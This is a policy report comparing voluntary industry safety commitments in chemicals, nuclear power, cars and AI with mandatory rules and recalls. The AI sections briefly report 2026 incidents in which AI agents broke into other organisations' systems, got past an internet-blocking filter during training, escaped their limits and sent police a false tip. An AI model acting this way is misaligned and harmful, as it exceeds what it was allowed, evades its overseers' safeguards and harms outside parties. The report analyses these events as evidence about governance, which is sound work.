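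Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and concluded that, after correcting for the kinds of firm that joined, participants cut their releases more than non-participants but less than the programme's goals. Companies joined partly for the publicity and partly to avoid future liability and the cost of mandatory rules. The second motive is the one in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, in which firms regulate themselves to head off a law.

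Later researchers disagreed about how much of the fall in releases the programme caused. Releases were already declining when it began, and because the EPA measured progress from 1988, cuts made in the three years before the programme counted towards its goals. Innes and Sam report that when Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna allowed for this trend, the effect of participation disappeared.

*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) was more favourable to the programme. It again found significantly faster cuts among participants, but the effect was weaker when the analysis counted whole firms, rather than individual plants, as participants. Most likely, 33/50 had little or no effect and most of the decline would have happened anyway.

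Researchers could have this debate only because a law required companies to report their toxic releases. Companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts have proved biased in their favour, so Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which companies must report whether or not they join a voluntary programme. King and Lenox used the same register and wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A government that leaves safety measures voluntary may therefore still need to require reporting to find out whether they work.

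### The nuclear operators' institute

People who think an industry can regulate itself usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with an extraordinary transformation in how the industry ran its plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

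The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experts, many from rival operators, to inspect every American reactor about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that chief executives receive the findings in person. They also attend a closed session once a year where INPO ranks the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive told Claims Journal (2010).

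It is hard to know how much INPO itself contributed, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem for self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate INPO's effect either, because after Three Mile Island the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own requirements and operators gained years of experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s. The case for INPO's success therefore rests on detailed case studies, which provide good evidence of how the institute influenced managers but not of how many accidents it prevented.

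INPO was also much less voluntary than it looks. The National Academies report that the regulator considered stricter rules on management and training while the industry was setting up its own programmes. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own critical assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees, who called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Utilities at the time also faced little competition for customers, so an operator lost little by helping a neighbour run its plant better.

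Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the regulator, gives more credit to insurance. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes all reactor operators contribute to the damages if one of them has a major accident. He argues that this gave operators a financial reason to police each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is one commentator's opinion, but even on his account the pressure came from a statute. James Ellis, when he led INPO, did not claim that it could replace the government either. According to a slide in one of his talks, self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

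### Two carmaker pledges that became rules

In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that new cars sold by its members would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. Together the three groups sold about 90% of the cars in the EU, according to DieselNet's *EU* reference page on the agreements.

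Carmakers needed to cut emissions by an average of 2.2% a year to get from 186 grams to 140 in 13 years. Between 1998 and 2006 the annual cuts ranged from 0.6% to 2.2%, according to the ICCT, a research group on transport emissions, so even the best year only matched the required average. The ICCT blames the lack of any binding division of the cuts among companies. The associations made the promise as a whole, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to companies that sold small ones.

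In February 2007 the European Commission concluded that carmakers would miss the next goal, 120 grams by 2012, without further measures. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) then set a binding average of 130 grams for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Other measures were meant to deliver the remaining 10 grams. Each manufacturer got its own target and had to pay for every gram above it.

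According to the European Environment Agency, the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, so the industry had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. By 2015 the average had fallen to about 120 grams, comfortably below the binding limit. It fell by about 3.5% a year over that period, much faster than under the pledge.

The rule does not account for all of the improvement. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) points out that record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide were also pushing carmakers towards efficiency in 2008. Some companies were already launching fuel-saving models because they expected the regulation. Carmakers also became better at passing the laboratory test, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew considerably, so the real improvement was smaller than the official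 one. A binding target gives companies a stronger reason to cut emissions, but also a stronger reason to game the test.

The American pledge went better. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold almost all new cars in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new light vehicles by September 2022. These systems detect an imminent collision and brake if the driver does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimated that the agreement would get them into new cars three years sooner than a regulation would. By 2023, roughly nine in ten new cars had automatic emergency braking.

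However, the promised standard was low. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, and it did not have to recognise pedestrians. Congress ordered a mandatory minimum standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle in front at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

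The carmakers' trade group sued over the automatic emergency braking rule in January 2025, calling it "practically impossible with available technology", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* responds that NHTSA has shown that cars can meet the rule, and that companies had five years to improve their weaker systems. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was drafting a proposal to give carmakers two more years.

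| | European carbon dioxide pledge | American braking pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 140 g/km on average by 2008 (made in 1998) | Automatic braking on virtually all new light vehicles by September 2022 (made in 2016) |
| Result | About 154 g/km in 2008, or roughly 70% of the promised cut | Roughly nine in ten new cars by 2023 |
| Later rule | 130 g/km, phased in from 2012 to 2015 | Collision avoidance up to 62 mph and pedestrian detection day and night |
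| Status of the rule | Carmakers met it; tighter limits have since replaced it | Deadline of September 2029 for most carmakers; lawsuit on hold and a two-year delay in preparation as of April 2026 |

The braking pledge is the best case for voluntary action. It put modest systems into most new cars, while the stronger federal standard has yet to take effect five years after Congress ordered it. But the carmakers had promised something cheap that they could advertise to buyers, and each company was responsible for its own cars. When the government asked for a more difficult version of the same technology, the industry went to court. Unlike a recall, the standard won't apply to cars already on the road, so every year of delay adds millions of vehicles with the weaker systems.

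### A randomised test of enforcement

The two rules suggest that mandatory requirements can achieve more than voluntary promises, but other things changed at the same time. The best evidence on enforcement comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the regulator had inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the regulator chose at random, safer companies could not select themselves into either group.

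Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected workplaces went on to have 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no detectable effect on whether companies stayed in business, or on their sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. A sample of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but the results rule out the idea that an ordinary inspection commonly ruins a business.

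Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later study of a federal programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The team reported in a 2023 article that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9%. Two randomised studies with similar results are much stronger evidence than anything available on Responsible Care or INPO.

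The workplaces in both groups had to obey the same safety law, though, so the experiments measured what an inspector's visit adds to a legal duty, not how a law compares with a voluntary code. Inspectors also knew what to look for, such as a missing guard on a saw, and could order the company to fix it. They would probably achieve less where experts still disagree about which precautions work.

### What the successes had in common

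*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways a voluntary programme can fail. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones, members may do less than they promised, and other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Outside monitoring and sanctions deal with the first two problems. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should provide both, because a trade association has little desire to punish its own members and lacks the legal freedom to do so.

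The evidence only partly supports the idea that precise targets and outside monitoring make voluntary programmes work. Carmakers missed a precise carbon dioxide target despite official monitoring, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme added outside certification with no visible effect. Monitoring seems to do little unless someone will act on the results, and an industry-wide target has to be divided among individual companies to have much effect.

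The cost of keeping the promise also matters, perhaps as much as any feature of a programme's design. Companies did best when safety also saved them money or helped to sell the product, as with accident prevention and basic automatic brakes, and worst when they would have had to pay for a benefit that went mostly to other people. The five programmes are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how much each condition contributes. Only INPO met all of them, and a powerful regulator backed it.

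| Programme | Measurable target | Outside monitoring | Expulsion or sanctions | Credible threat of law | Shared losses from one member's accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No; companies set their own | None at first; certification from 2005 | Expulsion possible, but unused in the first decade | Moderate, after Bhopal | Reputation only | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
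| 33/50 | Yes, for the programme as a whole | Yes, through mandatory emissions reports | None | Moderate | Few | Small effect or none |
| INPO | Yes, with a ranking of plants | Yes, by INPO's inspectors and the federal regulator | Yes, including referral to the regulator | Strong | Strong: reputation, regulation and joint liability | Large improvement, but no comparison group |
| European carbon dioxide pledge | Yes, but only for each association | Yes, by the European Commission | None | Weak at first, strong from 2007 | Not applicable | Missed, with roughly 70% of the cut delivered |
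| American braking pledge | Yes, for each company | Yes, through published progress reports | None beyond bad publicity | Moderate | Few | Largely kept, at a low technical standard |

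## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers have made three sets of joint safety promises since 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had also published their own safety frameworks. Developers have visibly kept many of the promises that took little effort or helped sell their products. Most have published little evidence of whether they kept harder ones, such as protecting model weights from theft. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training and releases, which both say was a considerable sacrifice, but they did so only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

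| Commitment | Who made it | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models, protect their weights and publish what they can do | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework for severe risks and follow it | Nobody |
| Companies' own frameworks, from September 2023 | 12 companies by December 2025 | Add safeguards as models become more dangerous | The company itself and, since January 2026, California for large developers |
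| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

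1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests;
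7. study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so they would not have applied to a company that stayed behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was responsible for monitoring whether they did.

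In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

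The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 50–53% | IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 37–43% | Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those hardly develop models and so have few weights to guard, but Meta also scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.

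As in the older industries, AI companies did best where a safety measure also served their business. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

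The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The first group had two more months to act, but Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely to exist because those companies' practices already fit the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early. The same selection bias makes chemical companies hard to compare.

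The study measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may have acted without reporting it. Only the sixth of the eight promises was to publish information, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, because a detailed account of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. But three companies published enough to earn two-thirds of the points, so the others could probably disclose more.

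The method can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies received full marks for watermarking because they make no sound or image models and had nothing to mark.

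The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part of it and whether they would have done so without the commitment. No such report exists for the 2023 commitments. The closest thing is an article in MIT Technology Review. A year after the commitments were made, the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done. According to Wang and colleagues, six replied, and the magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information.

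### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

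METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. By that count, eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework ten months after the deadline. This is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

The 12 frameworks differ in how much they require. All of them describe safeguards for released models, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine give conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. The four without conditions for halting development are those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. METR recorded whether each element was present, which reveals little about its strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds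 and procedures that it "may utilize".

SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied a stricter standard. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The second finding is consistent with METR's count, because a company can promise to stop if the danger becomes too great without saying how it will recognise that point.

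The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies on their safety practices as well as their written plans. Its *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025 gave the best grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company scored above a D on preparing for threats to human survival.

A company could publish a weak framework and score low on these two assessments without breaking its promise, because the Seoul text let each company decide what risk was intolerable. Outsiders also can't tell from a framework whether staff follow it.

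Anthropic's own framework affected at least one release. In February 2025, its safety staff warned that the soon-to-launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing releases. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg reporting, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

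Under the policy at the time, a worse result would have required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not have put them in place at once, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone the launch. The test results required neither, so the episode shows that the company was willing to spend a week checking, but not what it would have done if the policy had required a six-month delay.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

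In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding rules, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. Both hopes were partly met. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, and California later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

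The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company made that pledge conditional. Under the third version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports about the risks of the company's models.

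Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test. It is a good reason for a common rule, but also a reason to doubt any single company's promise to stop, including the one Anthropic had been making since 2023.

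The new condition makes the pledge much weaker. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI. If a few months is not a significant lead, the company will seldom have to pause. The pledge will also lapse when competition is closest and a company has the most reason to cut corners.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. The second version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it publicly. Both companies' policies now let them lower their own requirements in response to a rival's actions, which their original promises did not indicate.

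### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign the accord.

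The accord is 308 words long. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
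4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they would follow the steps whether or not a law required it (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The National reports that the agreement was billed as "morally binding".

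The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who is responsible inside a company, but less specific about what that person must do. The 2023 commitments did not include a board committee or an auditor to check the company's controls, but they did include specific guidelines for tests and public reports. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks such guidelines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed an auditor or chosen a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

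Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, fit the companies making them and allow the public to verify compliance. The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 text did, since five of the six are leading model developers and the sixth, Nvidia, also publishes models. But it is less precise, because two companies could adopt very different controls and both truthfully claim to have "robust" ones. Reports under the accord go to a committee of each company's own board, so the public may learn little about compliance unless the company publishes them.

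Companies carried out a good part of what they promised in 2023, and in 2026 two of them began to do something more expensive. Myers West's statement that self-regulation in the industry had consistently "failed to work" therefore goes further than the evidence.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

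A second, wider pause followed in September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

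These measures delayed OpenAI's work but did not change its direction. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that the pause was temporary and that the company announced more powerful models in the following months. Altman and Brockman still write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

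On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Smaller research projects are continuing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, with more than 100 others to follow. It has also begun to confine its most sensitive models to computers with tightly restricted access.

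Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, staff may not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. They may use it for safety and security research if they have found it safe to run inside the company. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes Anthropic's shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that the company may lengthen it.

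Outsiders can't easily judge the size of the sacrifice. If the American lead over China is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. He also writes of "costly delays" to releases. But Scripps News points out that Anthropic, while pausing the general release of new frontier models, has continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines.

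Investors did not appear to mind. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise may have had little to do with safety, because the same essay described how the company was using Claude to replace software it had bought from others, and shares in several software companies fell. Still, a listed company can evidently announce a delay of this length without its share price collapsing.

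The delay also has to be weighed against Anthropic's pace. METR's researchers reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at twice its old speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still makes about 77% more progress in a year than it did before. The six weeks of extra safety work may be valuable, but the delay slows Anthropic only relative to what it could otherwise have done.

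METR could make that estimate because Anthropic had given it access. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to match this. thezvi, who welcomed both promises, says that neither company has given evaluators all of that access, because each also wants to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic has partly kept its promise, and the public has learned something uncomfortable about the company as a result, which is better evidence of good faith than another published policy would be.

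### Restraint before and after incidents

If companies hold back only after an accident or when a law is likely, voluntary restraint will usually come too late to protect the first victims. The dates of the main decisions are a rough test of whether companies behave this way.

| Decision | What the company gave up | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022: Anthropic keeps its first Claude model private | An early lead, and probably billions of dollars | No known incident |
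| February 2025: Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | A warning from its own staff |
| August 2026: OpenAI pauses part of its training | Two weeks of that work | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| September 2026: OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use | An undisclosed amount of time | An agent had got past internet restrictions, after a summer of other incidents |
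| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Its researchers had raised concerns, after the same incidents |
| November 2026: Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Its models had breached three organisations, and Democrats had won control of Congress |

Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022 is the best evidence that a developer will restrain itself without outside pressure. The company had about 50 staff, and the chatbot was more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He kept testing it instead of releasing it, partly because he feared starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". A company can therefore act before anything goes wrong, but it can lose a great deal of money without making the public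 noticeably safer if a rival releases a similar product.

All of the larger delays in 2026 came after July, when OpenAI and Anthropic first disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. OpenAI twice paused training in direct response to incidents. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was more preventive, since it acted on its researchers' concerns before the public had access to the model. But those researchers had just spent a summer dealing with agents that escaped their limits, so their managers had more reason to listen.

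Anthropic says its delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". That may well be true in the narrow sense that no new break-in caused it. But the delay came four months after the company disclosed its three breaches, and less than two months after it disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The timing does not discredit the decision, since a company that discovers such things would be right to slow down, but it does mean that the company learned of the danger partly through harm to others.

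Publicity has also influenced how developers keep their commitments. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026, but according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. By then public opinion had become a problem for the whole industry. In a poll reported by The National, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

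The threat of regulation explains some of these decisions better than others. When OpenAI paused training in September, Trump was praising the industry's "self-policing" and a strict federal law looked unlikely, so the prospect of one doesn't explain the pause well, although state laws and the coming election may have played some part. By the end of November a federal law looked more likely, because Democrats were about to take over both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Scripps News notes that Amodei's November essay went further than the accord he had signed in September, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for binding rules. It might ask for them to shape a law that it expects anyway, or because its leaders believe what they say.

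Incidents best explain the timing of voluntary measures. Legislatures also tend to act after disasters, so mandatory rules often have the same weakness. But a law remains in force after attention fades, while a company that has paused training can resume as soon as it decides it is ready.

### Whether the commitments reduced harm

Nobody has shown that any of these commitments reduced harm. The best evidence concerns what companies promised and, to a lesser extent, what they did. For example, Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. If accurate, this is a real change in practice, but it does not show that thieves or runaway agents would have exploited those flaws. The total also counts a trivial flaw the same as one that would have let someone steal a model.

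Companies that scored well on the White House commitments still had serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three best scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, and all three disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations. So did Meta, which had come joint fifth. These companies also build the most capable agents and test them most heavily for hacking, so they had more opportunities for this kind of accident than Adobe or Salesforce. The incidents therefore don't show that the commitments failed or made matters worse.

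There is no comparison between companies that made voluntary commitments and similar companies that did not. The United States has hardly any in the second group, because nearly every leading developer signed in 2023 and again in 2026. Researchers face the same difficulty with the nuclear operators' institute, which every American operator joined. Comparing a company with its own past is no easier, because its models change completely within a year.

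Incident counts are also unreliable while companies decide for themselves how thoroughly to search. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A company that reviewed none would have had nothing to report and looked safer. If Anthropic reports only one breach in 2027, the training delay might be the reason, but so might better-configured tests, fewer agents or a less thorough search. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the number of incidents per million agent tasks, counted in the same way at several companies, before and after each measure.

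Anthropic's waiting period would be easier to study than most of the other commitments. The company could record when its staff find each serious flaw in a new model. If they found most flaws in the first two weeks, the wait would be long enough to catch them before the model could affect its successor. If they found most between the third and tenth weeks, 14 days would be too short, and there would be some evidence for Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days.

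## How product recalls work and what they achieve

American regulators describe most recalls as voluntary, because the company agrees to them without a formal order. But the law usually requires the company to report the danger, and in most industries the regulator can order a recall if the company refuses. Recalls repair most of the newer cars they cover, but only a small share of the household goods already in buyers' homes. They probably prevent some accidents, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. A software update can now deliver a repair to almost every affected car, which makes it easy to overlook whether the repair works.

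### Household products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees goods such as toys, furniture and appliances. If three customers tell the maker of an electric heater that its cord has melted, the company may take about 10 working days to investigate. Once it has information that suggests a serious hazard, it must report to the agency within 24 hours. CPSC staff advise companies to report when in doubt.

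A company must report a product that poses an unreasonable risk even if the product meets every safety standard and has no defect, as In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report* explains. The agency also considers foreseeable misuse when it judges how likely further injuries are, so a company can't dismiss the melted cords by blaming customers who left the heater on overnight.

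The company and the agency then negotiate a corrective action plan. Under the Fast Track programme, the company must be ready to carry out its plan within 20 working days. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the plan must include a full refund or a tested repair or replacement, a joint news release, posters in shops and arrangements for collecting the goods. In return, as the CPSC recall handbook indicates, the agency makes no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. This helps a company that expects lawsuits, because injured customers could cite such a finding.

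If the company refuses to cooperate, the CPSC can bring a case before an administrative judge and, after a hearing, order a recall. It rarely does this, partly because the process is slow. The agency filed a complaint against Amazon in July 2021 over about 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. It issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued to overturn it two months later. Amazon had stopped selling the items and offered buyers credits long before the final order, but the dispute continued over what else it owed them.

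### Vehicles

A carmaker must report to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the company can send basic information first and the rest as it becomes available. It must also notify owners, normally within 60 days of telling NHTSA, and repair the defect for free. NHTSA monitors the recall until it is complete.

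The five days begin only when the company decides that it has a safety defect, so it can postpone the deadline by continuing to study the problem. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for roughly a decade before the company began its recall in February 2014. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

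Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 to make regulators less dependent on manufacturers' judgement, after failures of Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles had killed more than 200 people. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set out the resulting early-warning system. Manufacturers must regularly report data such as deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they have identified a defect. They must also send NHTSA copies of their notices to dealers and owners every month and report foreign safety recalls within five days, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*.

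A regulator can spot a pattern in these data before the manufacturer admits to one, but it may also miss it. NHTSA staff considered investigating airbag failures in the General Motors cars in 2007 and again in 2010 and decided against it both times.

NHTSA can also order a recall after investigating and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, though it may need a court to enforce the order. Manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, but NHTSA's investigations influence others, according to the agency's booklet *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*.

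### Food, medical devices and medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has different recall powers over different products because Congress granted those powers piecemeal. It has been able to order recalls of medical devices since 1990 and of most food since 2011, but it can only ask companies to recall most medicines.

| Product | When the company must tell the regulator | Can the regulator order a recall? |
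|---|---|---|
| Household products | Within 24 hours of obtaining information that suggests a serious hazard | Yes, after a hearing |
| Vehicles | Within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety | Yes, after an investigation |
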